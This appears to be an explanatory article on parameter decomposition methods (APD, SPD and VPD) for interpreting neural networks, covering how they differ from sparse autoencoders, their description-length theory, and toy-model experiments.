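# Parameter decomposition: explaining neural networks by splitting their weights instead of their activations

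## Why decompose weights instead of activations

Parameter decomposition is a family of methods for reverse engineering a trained neural network by writing its weights as a sum of simpler parts, only a few of which matter for any one input. It belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain what a network does by working out the algorithm inside it. Most work in that field has studied activations, the numbers that pass through a network while it runs. Parameter decomposition instead starts from the weights, which stay fixed while the network runs.

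### Weights, activations and the search for parts

A neural network uses a series of layers to turn an input, such as a passage of text, into an output, such as a guess at the next word. The simplest kind of layer multiplies a list of numbers (a vector) by a table of numbers (a matrix), then applies a nonlinear function to the result, often the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The entries of the matrices are the network's weights, or parameters. They are set during training and are then the same for every input. The vectors that pass between layers are the activations, which change with each input. *Towards Scalable Parameter Decomposition*, a 2025 post from the interpretability company Goodfire, compares weights to a program's source code and activations to its runtime variables.

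The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions it acts on, which is at most the smaller of its row and column counts. A rank-one matrix has the form $uv^\top$, where $u$ and $v$ are vectors. Multiplying it by an input $x$ gives $u(v \cdot x)$, which is $u$ scaled by how strongly $x$ points along $v$.

To explain a network, researchers need to break it into parts. Some obvious candidates from the architecture are single neurons, whole layers, and attention heads, which work in parallel to move information between positions in a text. None of these is a dependable unit, because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things, and one representation can spread over many neurons, several heads or more than one layer. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) point out in *Interpretability in Parameter Space* that a neuron-by-neuron account of a network would be perfectly accurate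 but still a poor explanation, because it would be needlessly long and its pieces would have mixed meanings. The case against using heads as units is weaker than the case against neurons. Lee Sharkey, a co-author of the paper, told Daniel Filan in *Lee Sharkey on Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition* that the case against heads rests on toy examples and some empirical evidence.

Superposition makes the problem worse. A network in superposition stores or computes more things than it has dimensions or neurons by letting them overlap. In one standard toy example, a network compresses five input quantities into a two-dimensional space. Five directions in a plane cannot all be at right angles, so each quantity leaks a little into the others. The network can still recover the quantities because few are active at once and the ReLU cuts off the small leaked values.

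### How sparse autoencoders and transcoders work

The most popular tool for untangling superposition has been the sparse autoencoder, or SAE. It rests on the assumption that a network represents things as overlapping directions in its activations. An SAE is a second, small network that takes an activation vector $x$, turns it into a much longer list $h$, and rebuilds the original from that list:

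$$h = f(W_E(x - b_D) + b_E), \qquad x' = W_D h + b_D$$

Here $W_E$ and $W_D$ are learned matrices, $b_E$ and $b_D$ are learned offsets, and $f$ is a function such as the ReLU. Training pushes $x'$ towards $x$ while keeping most entries of $h$ at zero. Each entry of $h$ is a latent, and the matching column of $W_D$ is the direction it represents. Researchers or a language model then label each latent based on the texts on which it is active. In the best-known demonstration, Anthropic amplified latents related to the Golden Gate Bridge until its model Claude mentioned the bridge in all its answers.

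A transcoder has the same form as an SAE, but it predicts a layer's output from the layer's input, so that it can replace the layer. Christopher Potts of Stanford University writes in *Methodological disaster zone* (2026), his notes to a song about interpretability research, that an SAE learns a sparse approximation of a representation, while a transcoder learns a sparse approximation of a computation.

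### The complaints

An SAE does not rebuild its input exactly, and Potts traces the error to sparsity. Without sparsity pressure, an SAE could copy its input through, because $h$ has far more entries than $x$, but this would explain nothing. More sparsity makes the latents look more interpretable but makes the SAE a less trustworthy account of the network. Braun and colleagues argue that transcoders cannot avoid this problem either. A transcoder with a finite dictionary imitates a layer by adding up simple functions, but the layer may use quite different nonlinear functions that no such sum matches.

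SAEs also don't give a single, fixed set of latents. When researchers train a larger SAE on the same activations, broad latents split into narrower ones, which is known as feature splitting. Braun and colleagues give the example of a layer that only applies one linear map to its input. A transcoder could keep lowering its training loss by describing this layer with more and more latents, each active on a smaller part of the data, even though the layer itself is no more complex. Each extra latent also adds connections to the next layer's latents. Goodfire says that newer designs, including Matryoshka SAEs, which nest small dictionaries inside larger ones, have shown promising results as partial remedies.

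The directions of the latents also form patterns that the method does not explain. The directions for the days of the week lie in order on a circle. The latent for Einstein points in much the same direction as latents for German things, physics and famous people. If latents were the basic units of the network's computation, they should not have this shared structure. Sharkey suggested to Filan that latents for German things point in similar directions because later layers apply the same "German" computation to all of them. He conceded that decomposing the computations might reveal another geometry that would also need explaining.

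A more general objection is that activations are the results of a computation, not the machinery that performs it. *Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, argues that SAEs are likely to find "features of the activations, not features of the model". Its example is a network that represents blue squares, red squares, blue circles and red circles, and whose later layers read colour and shape separately. An SAE with four latents could learn blue, red, square and circle, with two active on each input. It will instead learn one latent for each combination, because then only one is active at a time and the sparsity penalty is lower. These latents misdescribe how the network uses the information, and the activations alone can't reveal the mistake because it depends on what the later layers read.

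This argument has limits. One of its authors agreed in the comments that it was .

The same researchers partly exempted transcoders from their criticism, because transcoders account for both what a layer does and what it outputs, but they doubted that the plain version handles all their counterexamples. A reader replying to the post raised a difficulty for the weight-based approach, arguing that one cannot judge the safety of a classifier that separates A from B without knowing what A and B are, however much one knows about its weights.

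In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) present the current version of this criticism and extend it to transcoders. They credit activation-based methods with significant advances in understanding what networks represent. But they object that a transcoder's functions have a different form from the network's own, so it is hard to trace the transcoder's explanation back to the weights. That makes it difficult to edit the weights with predictable results, or to foresee how the network will behave on unfamiliar data. Researchers have also struggled to make one activation-based method work for both attention layers and the layers of neurons between them. The papers on parameter decomposition cite *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) for a longer list of problems.

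Enthusiasm for SAEs had faded by then, for practical reasons as much as theoretical ones. Potts recounts that AxBench, a benchmark from his own group, showed simple baselines beating SAEs at steering a model's behaviour, and that Anthropic turned to transcoders and their relatives in March 2025. In a December 2025 post, a team led by Neel Nanda questioned the whole goal of completely reverse engineering large models. That doubt applies at least as much to parameter decomposition, which has the same goal. However, *Steering LLMs?* (2026) found that with a better way of labelling latents, SAEs steer models about as well as AxBench's baseline using LoRA, a lightweight form of fine-tuning. This is good evidence that SAEs are useful for control, but it does not answer the complaints about splitting and geometry, because a latent can steer a model well without being a unit of the model's own computation.

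### One fact, one direction

All of a network's weights, laid end to end, make one long vector, which is a single point in parameter space. Braun and colleagues propose splitting this vector into a sum of vectors called parameter components, each of which does one job. Their example is a network with a single mechanism for storing the fact that the sky is blue. The weights involved may belong to many neurons across several layers, but Braun and colleagues contend that one vector in parameter space implements the fact. Changing the weights along that vector changes the output on inputs where the network uses the fact. On other inputs, ablating the vector, or removing it from the weights, should leave the output the same.

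The paper sets three criteria for a good decomposition. The components must add up to the original weights (parameter faithfulness), the network should need as few of them as possible on any one input (minimality), and each should involve as little machinery as possible, measured mainly by rank (simplicity). Without simplicity, the entire network would count as a single component. Parameter faithfulness is meant to prevent feature splitting. For the layer that applies one linear map, one component is enough, and if more were added, the components would no longer sum to the original weights.

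Parameter decomposition assumes that a network uses only some of its mechanisms on each input. Sharkey told Filan that some small networks trained on arithmetic may use all of them every time, in which case the method would return the original network undivided. He was willing to accept that outcome because such networks differ a good deal from language models.

Proponents of parameter decomposition give several reasons for looking for mechanisms in parameter space. Training adjusts the weight vector step by step, so whatever mechanisms a network acquires must end up in it. A mechanism should fall somewhere between the zero vector, which does nothing, and the full weight vector, which does everything the network does. A vector in parameter space can cross neurons, heads and layers, take part in superposition, and act on several dimensions at once, as a mechanism for days of the week might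 need to. Since every neural network has weights, the approach should in principle work on any architecture.

Filan remarked that a component might consist of three times one weight minus twice another, which seems an odd thing to call a part. Braun and colleagues reply that established ways of factoring matrices allow such combinations and still give meaningful pieces. A more serious difficulty is that a weight matrix can be split in many ways, and the weights alone do not show which pieces the network uses on real data. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, conclude that weights and activations need to be studied together. In their formulation, a transcoder is a special case of parameter decomposition, so the two approaches are less distinct than the earlier papers suggest.

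### A different meaning for "feature"

Interpretability researchers often talk about features but have no agreed definition of the term. If any function of the input counts, then "cat OR car" is as good a feature as "cat". If a feature must be a property that people can interpret, this excludes concepts that humans do not yet understand. Another proposal defines features as the properties that a large enough network would reliably dedicate a neuron to, but this defines one network's features by reference to another network.

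Braun and colleagues suggest defining a feature as a property of the input that activates a particular mechanism. Under this definition, "cat" and "car" are separate features if the network has separate mechanisms for them, and "cat OR car" is a feature only if the network has a mechanism dedicated to that combination. Components are then steps in the network's algorithm, and features are the input properties that activate them.

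The definition depends on how well founded the idea of a mechanism is. Sharkey told Filan that he had not decided whether there is one true decomposition to find or only a shortest and most convenient description. Bushnaq and colleagues also note that one must first accept that such mechanisms exist outside toy networks.

### Why older factorisations fall short

Researchers have already found interpretable structure by splitting up weight matrices with singular value decomposition (SVD) and non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF). SVD writes a matrix as a sum of rank-one pieces whose reading directions are at right angles to one another, as are their writing directions. NMF approximates a matrix by a product of two matrices without negative entries.

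Both methods can yield too few components. According to Braun and colleagues, the number of components is at most the rank of the matrix. The toy network described above squeezes five quantities into two dimensions with a matrix of two rows and five columns. Its natural mechanisms are the five columns, one for each quantity, and each column, with zeros elsewhere, is a rank-one matrix. But the whole matrix has rank two, so SVD can return only two components, each mixing several mechanisms. The same problem arises in any network that relies on superposition. SVD also works on one matrix at a time, while a mechanism may span several layers.

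Bushnaq and colleagues describe their method as similar to SVD, except that it allows more pieces than the matrix's rank and groups parts of the matrix by their effects on the rest of the network. Because the pieces can outnumber the rank, infinitely many sets of them add up to the same matrix, so the method needs its other criteria to choose among them.

### From APD to VPD

Dan Braun, Lucius Bushnaq, Stefan Heimersheim, Jake Mendel and Lee Sharkey introduced the approach at Apollo Research in January 2025, with a method called Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition (APD). Each of its components was as large as the whole network, so it needed a great deal of compute, and it worked only with carefully tuned settings.

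*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, June 2025) replaced these components with rank-one pieces of single matrices, called subcomponents, and tested which ones a network needs by ablating them at random. All three were at Goodfire by then, although Bushnaq and Braun had done most of their work on the paper at Apollo. Sharkey had cofounded Apollo and served as its Chief Strategy Officer, according to his profile from MATS, a research training programme (*Lee Sharkey*).

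Adversarial Parameter Decomposition (VPD) followed on May 5, 2026, when Goodfire first published *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* on its website. VPD adds ablations chosen to break the network's output, and the paper applies it to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. In September 2026, Cao and colleagues at the University of Florida tested a variant grounded in activations on a single weight matrix of a much larger model, Qwen-3-8B.

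## The theoretical argument: from short descriptions to a training procedure

Many different sums equal a network's weights. To choose among them, Braun and colleagues first define when a component is inactive on an input, then look for the decomposition whose active components take the fewest bits to describe. APD and SPD both approximate that search by gradient descent, the usual way of training networks, which repeatedly adjusts numbers in the direction that lowers a loss.

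### When a component counts as inactive

Let $\theta^*$ be the network's weight vector, $P_1, \dots, P_C$ the components, and $f(x \mid \theta)$ the output on input $x$ with weights $\theta$. Parameter faithfulness requires that

$$\theta^* = \sum_{c=1}^{C} P_c.$$

The obvious test of whether components are inactive on an input is to switch them off. Set $s_c(x)$ to 1 for the few active components and to 0 for the rest, and require that

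$$f\Big(x \,\Big|\, \sum_c s_c(x)\,P_c\Big) \approx f(x \mid \theta^*).$$

This test is too weak, as a counterexample from Braun and colleagues shows. Let $P_1, \dots, P_{C-1}$ be expert networks, each specialised in one task that the original network can do, but with insides that have nothing to do with the original's. Then define the last component as the remainder:

$$P_C = \theta^* - \sum_{c=1}^{C-1} P_c.$$

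The components now add up exactly, and on every input a single expert gives the right output. The decomposition passes both tests but explains nothing about the original network. In 2026, Bushnaq and colleagues gave a more extreme version, in which each training input has its own component, chosen to give the right output on that input alone. Anyone could build this lookup table without examining the network's internals.

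Braun and colleagues therefore adopt a stricter test. Active components keep a multiplier of 1, while each inactive component may have any multiplier between 0 and 1, independently of the others. The output must stay roughly the same for every combination of these multipliers.

The expert networks fail this test. For an input that belongs to the first expert, setting every other component to half strength changes the weights to $\tfrac{1}{2}\theta^* + \tfrac{1}{2}P_1$, because the other components add up to $\theta^* - P_1$. This is the average of two unrelated networks, and there is no reason to expect it to compute what either of them does. The stricter test also counts two components as active if they cancel each other out, meaning that removing both leaves the output unchanged but removing either one alone changes it.

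In the later work, Bushnaq and colleagues call this requirement mechanistic faithfulness. Without it, researchers could not combine explanations of single inputs into an explanation of the network. If one set of components accounts for the output on one input and a second set accounts for the output on another, a faithful decomposition should still give the right output on both inputs when the two sets are used together.

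### Why splitting should not pay

The case for parameter decomposition relies on its resistance to feature splitting. The first explanation for this resistance was that extra components would change the sum, which must equal the network's weights. The counterexample shows that this is only part of the reason at most, since a remainder component can always correct the sum. The resistance must therefore depend on the stricter test as well.

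Suppose a layer copies a two-dimensional input unchanged, and every input in the data points at 0, 45, 90 or 135 degrees. The natural decomposition is one component of rank two. Another decomposition has four rank-one components, one for each angle, each copying the part of the input that lies along its direction. These four add up to twice the copying matrix, so a fifth component, equal to minus the copying matrix, is needed to make the sum correct. One rank-one component is enough to copy each input, which looks like an improvement on the single rank-two component.

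If the layer receives the input $(1, 0)$ and the 45-degree component stays on, as the stricter test permits, the component adds $(0.5, 0.5)$ and changes the output from $(1, 0)$ to $(1.5, 0.5)$. The component therefore doesn't count as inactive on this input, and the split decomposition loses its apparent advantage. A transcoder doesn't have to pass this test, because its unused latents aren't required to leave the output unchanged when someone turns them on.

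### Counting the bits

Under the minimum description length principle, the best account of some data is the one that takes the fewest bits to state. Braun and colleagues apply this principle to the components that a network uses on each input. If a message records how strongly each component affected the output, using $\alpha$ bits per strength, a dense code that lists all $C$ strengths takes $C\alpha$ bits. A sparse code lists strengths only for the active components, but it must also include their indices, which takes another $\log_2 C$ bits per active component.

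With $C = 1024$ and $\alpha = 8$, an index takes 10 bits. The dense code uses 8,192 bits for every input, while the sparse code uses $5 \times (10 + 8) = 90$ bits when five rank-one components are active.

A component of higher rank acts on several directions at once, and Braun and colleagues charge $\alpha$ bits for each. The description length for an input is then

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MDL}}(x) = \sum_{\text{active } c} \Big( \log_2 C + \alpha \sum_l \operatorname{rank}(P_{c,l}) \Big),$$

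where $P_{c,l}$ is the part of component $c$ that lies in weight matrix $l$. The first term counts active components and so expresses minimality. The second adds up their ranks and expresses simplicity.

The formula also settles when two pieces should count as one. Two rank-one components that are always active together cost 36 bits apart. Merged into one component of rank two, they need only one index and cost 26. If they are sometimes active separately, merging wastes bits on the inputs that need only one of them. Take the inputs that use at least one of the two, and let $q$ be the share of these that use both. Kept apart, the two cost $(1+q)(\log_2 C + \alpha)$ bits on average, while the merged component always costs $\log_2 C + 2\alpha$. Merging therefore pays when

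$$q > \frac{\alpha}{\alpha + \log_2 C},$$

which is $8/18$, or about 44%, in this example.

$\alpha$ enters the derivation as a number of bits of precision, but in practice the researcher chooses it, and the choice sets the resolution of the decomposition. The threshold falls to 17% with $\alpha = 2$ and rises to 75% with $\alpha = 30$. At $\alpha = 0$, rank adds nothing to the description length, so everything merges and the method returns the original network. The shortest description therefore depends on the choice of $\alpha$. The algorithm that groups subcomponents in the 2026 work relies on the same trade-off, and Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that they did not search very carefully for the best $\alpha$.

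Counting $\alpha$ bits for each unit of rank is also open to question. Soon after the APD paper came out, a reader pointed out that a merged component needs only one strength to indicate whether it is on, so describing it should take $\log_2 C + \alpha$ bits whatever its rank. One of the authors replied that the scheme stores a strength for every rank-one piece, but admitted that he could not yet say what the receiver of the message would use the extra numbers for. If the objection holds, description length justifies minimality but not the penalty on rank, which is a sensible addition that needs a separate justification.

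The result also depends on the data. Filan asked Sharkey to imagine decomposing a car. The steering wheel and the speedometer are both in use whenever the car is running, so the method might report them as one part. Sharkey agreed that to tell two mechanisms apart, researchers must include situations in which one is used without the other. VPD still has this limitation. In a discussion of the 2026 paper, Bushnaq and colleagues said the method would struggle to separate many circuits in one layer if the network used all of them at every position of every text.

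### How APD works

Gradient descent can't minimise this description length directly, because the number of active components and their ranks change in jumps. APD replaces both with quantities that change smoothly. It starts from random components, each of which can span the entire network, and repeats the following steps on batches of inputs:

1. Run the original network and compute the gradient of each output with respect to the weights, meaning how much the output would change if each weight changed slightly.
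2. Use the gradients to estimate how much each component matters on each input. This estimate is the component's attribution.
3. Keep the $k$ components with the largest attributions and discard the rest.
4. Run the network again with only the sum of the kept components as its weights, and measure how far the output is from the original.
5. Adjust the components to reduce that error, their complexity, and the gap between their sum and the original weights.

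For a network with $d$ outputs $f_1, \dots, f_d$, the attribution of component $P_c$ is

$$A_c(x) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{o=1}^{d}\big(\nabla_\theta f_o(x \mid \theta^*) \cdot P_c\big)^2}.$$

The product inside the brackets is a linear estimate of how much removing $P_c$ would change output $o$. In practice, APD picks the largest attributions across a whole batch, so $k$ is the average number of active components per input, and some inputs can have more than others. In some experiments, Braun and colleagues also trained the second run to reproduce some of the network's hidden activations, because a different computation might otherwise produce the right output.

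For complexity, APD uses the Schatten norm in place of rank. The rank of a matrix is the number of its non-zero singular values, which are the sizes of the rank-one pieces that SVD produces. APD raises each singular value $\lambda$ to a power $p$ below 1 and adds up the results. With $p = 1/2$, two singular values of 1 cost 2, while a single one of 2 costs about 1.4. The penalty therefore favours putting a component's strength into few directions. The full loss is

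$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{faithfulness}} + \beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{minimality}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{simplicity}},$$

where the first term is the squared difference between the original weights and the sum of the components, the second is the output error from step 4, and $\beta$ is another weighting that the researcher sets.

APD never applies the strict test during training, because trying every combination of partial ablations would take far too many runs. Braun and colleagues instead rely on the attributions to identify components that are really inactive. The second run applies the weaker test by removing all the discarded components at once.

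### What was wrong with APD, and what Sharkey would keep

Memory was the most obvious problem, because APD stores many network-sized components and their number could grow with the number of weights. In the worst case, a network with a million weights would require storing on the order of a trillion numbers. Braun and colleagues replied that mechanisms are probably of low rank, which would allow versions that use less memory, and that training SAEs for every layer and then working out their connections might take even more resources.

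Choosing $k$ was a second difficulty. Suppose a task has 100 input features, each present 1% of the time. On average one is present, but some batches have more and some have fewer, so a fixed $k$ forces APD to activate too many components on some batches and too few on others. Sharkey told Filan that the team had searched for values of $k$ that recovered the mechanisms they already knew were there, which isn't possible with a language model because its mechanisms aren't known in advance.

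Filan had expected the description-length principle to settle such choices, much as it can be used to choose the degree of a polynomial when fitting data. Sharkey answered that one must first fix some quantities, such as the output error and the level of simplicity, and then find the fewest active components that will do. He expected a Pareto frontier, a set of best available trade-offs, instead of one optimum. He hoped to fix the remaining quantities at levels low enough that the arbitrary choices would hardly matter.

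The attributions were also unreliable. Attention heads use a function called the softmax to divide their attention between positions in a text. When one position already receives nearly all of it, a small change to the weights has almost no effect, so the gradient is close to zero even though removing the component altogether might change the output a great deal. The opposite error also seems possible. Filan observed that pressing a car's brake pedal slightly would slow it down, so a gradient would count the brakes as active even when the driver was not braking. It is less clear how often such errors matter. In early versions, the team had tried removing components one at a time instead of using gradients, mostly on a small hand-built network, and noticed little difference.

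Sharkey wanted to replace gradient attributions and eliminate $k$, and he was open to a better measure of simplicity. He saw decomposing a network into directions in parameter space as the fundamental idea. He thought that requiring those directions to sum to the original weights was probably a powerful way to do this, though perhaps not the only one.

### How SPD works

SPD does away with both $k$ and the gradient attributions. Bushnaq and colleagues write each weight matrix $W^l$ as a sum of rank-one subcomponents:

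$$W^l \approx \sum_{c=1}^{C} \vec{U}^l_c (\vec{V}^l_c)^\top.$$

As in VPD, the subcomponents can outnumber the matrix's rank. For a matrix with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, a subcomponent takes 2,000 numbers to store instead of a million. Every subcomponent has rank one, the lowest possible, so SPD needs no penalty on rank. However, someone must later group the subcomponents into full parameter components. In the SPD paper, the researchers could do this by eye because they already knew what the components should be.

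Each subcomponent has a causal importance $g$ between 0 and 1, which says how far it must be left intact on a given input. A very small neural network predicts $g$ from a single number, the strength with which the layer's input points along the subcomponent's reading direction $\vec{V}^l_c$. SPD then multiplies the subcomponent by a random mask

$$m = g + (1 - g)\,r,$$

where $r$ is a random number between 0 and 1. The mask can therefore fall anywhere between $g$ and 1.

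| Causal importance $g$ | Range of the mask $m$ | Average mask | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | always 1 | 1 | SPD must leave the subcomponent intact |
| 0.2 | 0.2 to 1 | 0.6 | SPD may remove up to 80% of it |
| 0 | 0 to 1 | 0.5 | SPD may remove any amount, including all of it |

This applies the strict test during training. An unimportant subcomponent is sometimes almost fully on and sometimes almost fully off, independently of the others, and the output must stay about the same either way.

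SPD minimises a weighted sum of four losses. The faithfulness loss is the same as in APD. The stochastic reconstruction loss masks every matrix at once and measures the change in the output. Using so many random masks makes this signal noisy, so a third loss masks one layer at a time. The fourth, importance minimality, adds up $g^p$ over all subcomponents, for some positive power $p$. Without it, the small networks could set every $g$ to 1, remove nothing and reconstruct the output perfectly. With it, training pushes the $g$ values as low as they can go without changing the output too much.

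The fourth loss also gives SPD no incentive to split, unlike the sparsity penalty in an SAE. Suppose both used a penalty with $p = 2$. An SAE latent with an activation of 1 would have a penalty of 1, but two copies with activations of 0.5 would have a total penalty of only 0.5. In SPD, splitting a necessary subcomponent in two gives two necessary halves, each with an importance of about 1, so the penalty doubles. One SPD experiment seemed to show splitting when the researchers increased the weight on this loss. Bushnaq and colleagues later traced this to a mathematical error in the function that produces $g$, which had let importances fall below zero.

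### Could the masks do the computing?

Before SPD existed, a reader of the APD paper worried about replacing gradients with learned masks. In earlier work on finding circuits in networks, masks had picked out mechanisms the model did not have, and the reader thought the same could happen here. In the four-way split of the copying layer, for example, a mask that always picks the component matching the input's angle performs part of the layer's computation itself.

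One of the paper's authors replied that the strict definition of inactivity rules this out. If the output has to stay the same when inactive components are set to any strength between fully on and fully off, it can't depend on a clever choice of mask. The function that predicts the masks could then be arbitrarily powerful.

The reply is convincing if training enforces the strict test, but SPD tests only randomly drawn masks. Bushnaq and colleagues found that one random draw per training step was enough for the networks they studied. With many subcomponents, though, random draws rarely reach the extreme combinations. If ten particular subcomponents have $g = 0$ and do damage only when all their masks exceed 0.9, a random draw exposes the problem on average once in ten billion draws. VPD therefore adds masks chosen to do as much damage as possible.

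### Assumptions that could fail

Both methods assume that mechanisms add together in parameter space, which Braun and colleagues call parameter linearity. Neither method will recover well-defined mechanisms that combine in some other way. Existing mathematical constructions for computing in superposition support the assumption, because their mechanisms do add together, up to a small amount of noise. These constructions also imply that a network cannot hold more mechanisms than it has parameters, in which case requiring an exact sum need not exclude any real mechanisms. But trained networks may not work like these constructions. Braun and colleagues found that the assumption roughly held in their small networks and left the question open for larger ones.

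Because of noise, unused components may disturb the output a little even in an ideal decomposition, and in the worst combination these small disturbances could add up. A test that is too strict would then reject decompositions that researchers consider correct, while one that is too lax would accept the lookup table. Bushnaq and colleagues have no fully satisfying answer, but they suggest requiring a decomposition to be robust to the ablations that people would realistically perform when studying or editing a model.

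Rank is an imperfect measure of simplicity because it depends on how the network is divided into layers. Suppose one network performs a computation with a rank-one piece of a single matrix, and another spreads the same computation over rank-one pieces in two layers. With the numbers used above, the first component takes 18 bits and the second takes 26. Braun and colleagues accept that APD may have more trouble finding mechanisms that span many layers, and they would prefer a measure that ignores layer boundaries. Each SPD subcomponent lies within one matrix, so the grouping step has to reunite these mechanisms.

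A rank-one piece can also contain two unrelated mechanisms. If both write in the same direction $u$ but read from different directions $v_1$ and $v_2$, they add up to $u(v_1 + v_2)^\top$, which still has rank one. To discourage this, VPD adds a penalty on how often each subcomponent is active.

In 2026, Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledged a more basic limitation of the whole derivation. They want a short description of the computation a network performs on an input, including its nonlinear steps, but their method minimises the description length of the parameters used on that input, which they call "merely a proxy measure". A few simple weight vectors could still interact in complicated ways through the network's nonlinear functions, and the loss does not measure that complexity. Bushnaq and colleagues have no general measure of how simple a subcomponent's computation is, and regard finding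 one as an open problem.

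## Experiments on small networks with known mechanisms

To check whether a decomposition is right, researchers need a network whose mechanisms they already know. The first tests therefore used tiny networks, either trained on very simple tasks or written by hand. The researchers worked out what the mechanisms should be, ran the decomposition and compared the two. A match is stronger evidence when they are surer of the expected mechanisms, and how sure they can be varies a good deal between networks.

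### Five features in two dimensions

The simplest test uses the five-into-two network described earlier, which researchers call the toy model of superposition. It computes

$$\hat{x} = \text{ReLU}(W^\top W x + b),$$

where $W$ has two rows and five columns and $b$ is a learned offset. Each of the five inputs, or features, is non-zero only 5% of the time.

Braun and colleagues expect the mechanisms to be the five columns of $W$, because each column multiplies one feature. When a feature is zero, its column contributes nothing to the two-dimensional space and can be removed from that step. Removing it is harder to justify in the step back to five outputs, because $W^\top$ uses the same columns as reading directions, and these overlap. If the columns form a regular pentagon and have length one, a feature of strength 1 adds about 0.31 to each neighbour's output and subtracts about 0.81 from each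 of the other two. The offset and the ReLU cut off these unwanted contributions. They would also cut off smaller ones, so partly ablating the unused columns leaves the output about the same. *Making sense of parameter space decomposition* points out that two rank-one pieces could also add up to $W$, but most inputs would then need both.

Braun and colleagues matched each column of $W$ with the component whose corresponding column points in the most similar direction. The table gives the average cosine similarity of these pairs, which is 1 when the directions agree exactly, and the average ratio of their lengths. It also covers a larger network with 40 features in 10 dimensions. The SPD figures come from Bushnaq and colleagues.

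| Network | APD direction match | APD size ratio | SPD direction match | SPD size ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 features in 2 dimensions | 0.998 | 0.893 | 1.000 | 0.993 |
| 40 features in 10 dimensions | 0.996 | 0.935 | 1.000 | 1.010 |

A single component equal to the whole of $W$ would score a perfect 1 on both measures, so these scores do not prove that a method has separated the columns. The plots of the components are better evidence. Bushnaq and colleagues gave SPD 20 subcomponents for the smaller network. Five of them each came to represent one column, and the other 15 shrank to almost nothing.

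APD's size ratios show shrinkage. Its components point in the right direction but are 7 to 11% too short, and because all the components must still add up to $W$, other components must contain the missing part. Braun and colleagues suspect that the complexity penalty causes this, since making a component smaller reduces the penalty. SAEs have a similar problem, in that their latents are too weak. SPD penalises the causal importances instead of the size of the weights, so its penalty does not favour shorter components.

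APD was also hard to train on the smaller network. To get the result in the table, Braun and colleagues had to compute the attributions from the decomposed network instead of the original, a change that did not help elsewhere. SPD needed less tuning and gave the same result from different random starting points.

### A layer that should not split

Bushnaq and colleagues then made the test harder by inserting an identity matrix between the two halves of the network. This matrix copies its input, like the layer in the earlier argument about splitting. In the smaller version, five features pass through this two-by-two matrix, but its rank is only two. The correct decomposition therefore has five subcomponents for $W$ and two for the identity matrix.

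SPD found these seven, again with 20 subcomponents available for each matrix, and found the expected 40 and 10 in the larger version. APD failed to find the right mechanisms. The two subcomponents of the identity matrix are not meaningful individually, because many other pairs would add up to the same matrix. Both are active on every input, which indicates that they belong to one component.

This is direct evidence against feature splitting, though in the easiest possible case, a purely linear layer that the network uses all the time. The result also depends on the inputs. In *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026) decomposed the same network with a variant of the method that recovers only the mechanisms the network uses on chosen inputs. When they chose a single feature, they recovered only the part of the identity matrix that this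 feature uses, but with three features they recovered the whole matrix.

### A hundred functions on fifty neurons

The toy model of superposition does little computation on the features it stores, so Braun and colleagues designed a second network, which they called a toy model of compressed computation. It receives 100 inputs $x_i$ between −1 and 1, each non-zero 1% of the time, and must output $x_i + \text{ReLU}(x_i)$ for each. A fixed random matrix first maps the inputs into a space of 1,000 dimensions. An input matrix $W_{\text{in}}$ then maps this space to a layer of only 50 ReLU neurons, and an output matrix $W_{\text{out}}$ maps the neurons' activations back to it. A residual connection adds the result to the original 1,000-dimensional signal.

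The trained network treated all 100 inputs about equally, with several neurons contributing to each function. It had a lower error than the obvious strategy of giving 50 of the functions a neuron each and ignoring the other 50. Braun and colleagues concluded that the network had 100 mechanisms, one for each function, and that these mechanisms shared neurons.

APD found a component for each function, and each component used much the same neurons for its function as the original network. To test whether the components were separate, Braun and colleagues removed half of them at random. The error rose only a little when they kept the components for the active inputs, but it rose sharply when the removal included those components. This directly but only partially tested the assumption that mechanisms add together in parameter space.

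The separation was incomplete, because some components also carried part of a second function. This was partly due to $k$, the number of components that APD keeps. When APD kept an average of 1.28 components per input, it spread some functions over several components. More components performed two whole functions when the average was 1.

### The dispute over the output matrix

SPD also divided $W_{\text{in}}$ into 100 subcomponents, one for each input, with less shrinkage and without the mixing. APD had split $W_{\text{out}}$ into about 100 parts that roughly matched the inputs, but SPD found 50 subcomponents, many of which were active together even when only one input was present. Bushnaq and colleagues interpreted these as a single component of rank 50, meaning that the network uses the whole output matrix every time.

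Bushnaq and colleagues had not known beforehand which of the two answers to expect. They sided with SPD because its components reproduced the original computation more cleanly, and they blamed APD's answer on a badly chosen $k$. They also cited unpublished theoretical work that agreed with SPD. These are sensible reasons, but SPD's result for $W_{\text{out}}$ can't count as the recovery of a known answer, because the researchers partly relied on SPD itself to decide what the answer was.

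$W_{\text{out}}$ was also the matrix that seemed to split under a larger penalty on causal importance, the effect the researchers later traced to a mathematical error. It split into roughly one subcomponent per input. The output error was high at that setting, so the researchers had reason to reject the setting even without knowing the mechanisms.

A reader of the SPD announcement thought the result showed a weakness in the method. He considered $W_{\text{out}}$ the interesting part of the network because it had to unpack 100 functions from 50 neurons, and SPD had left it as one component. He was less impressed that SPD had split $W_{\text{in}}$, since 100 independent directions fit easily into 1,000 dimensions. An SPD author replied that when a network computes in superposition, separate outputs for each function would add a great deal of noise, so a single linear map is often the best use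 of $W_{\text{out}}$. By his account, one component was the correct result.

The reader's point about $W_{\text{in}}$ is harder to answer. A subcomponent that reads only input 7 outputs zero when input 7 is zero, so removing it then has no effect, whatever the neurons do next. Inputs this sparse make a split into 100 subcomponents natural even if the network has no clever way of sharing its neurons.

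### What the network was really doing

The network probably does not compute in superposition. In *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026) traced its low error to a side effect of its design. They first posted the result in 2025, and the SPD paper cites it in a footnote. One of them, Stefan Heimersheim, also co-wrote the APD paper.

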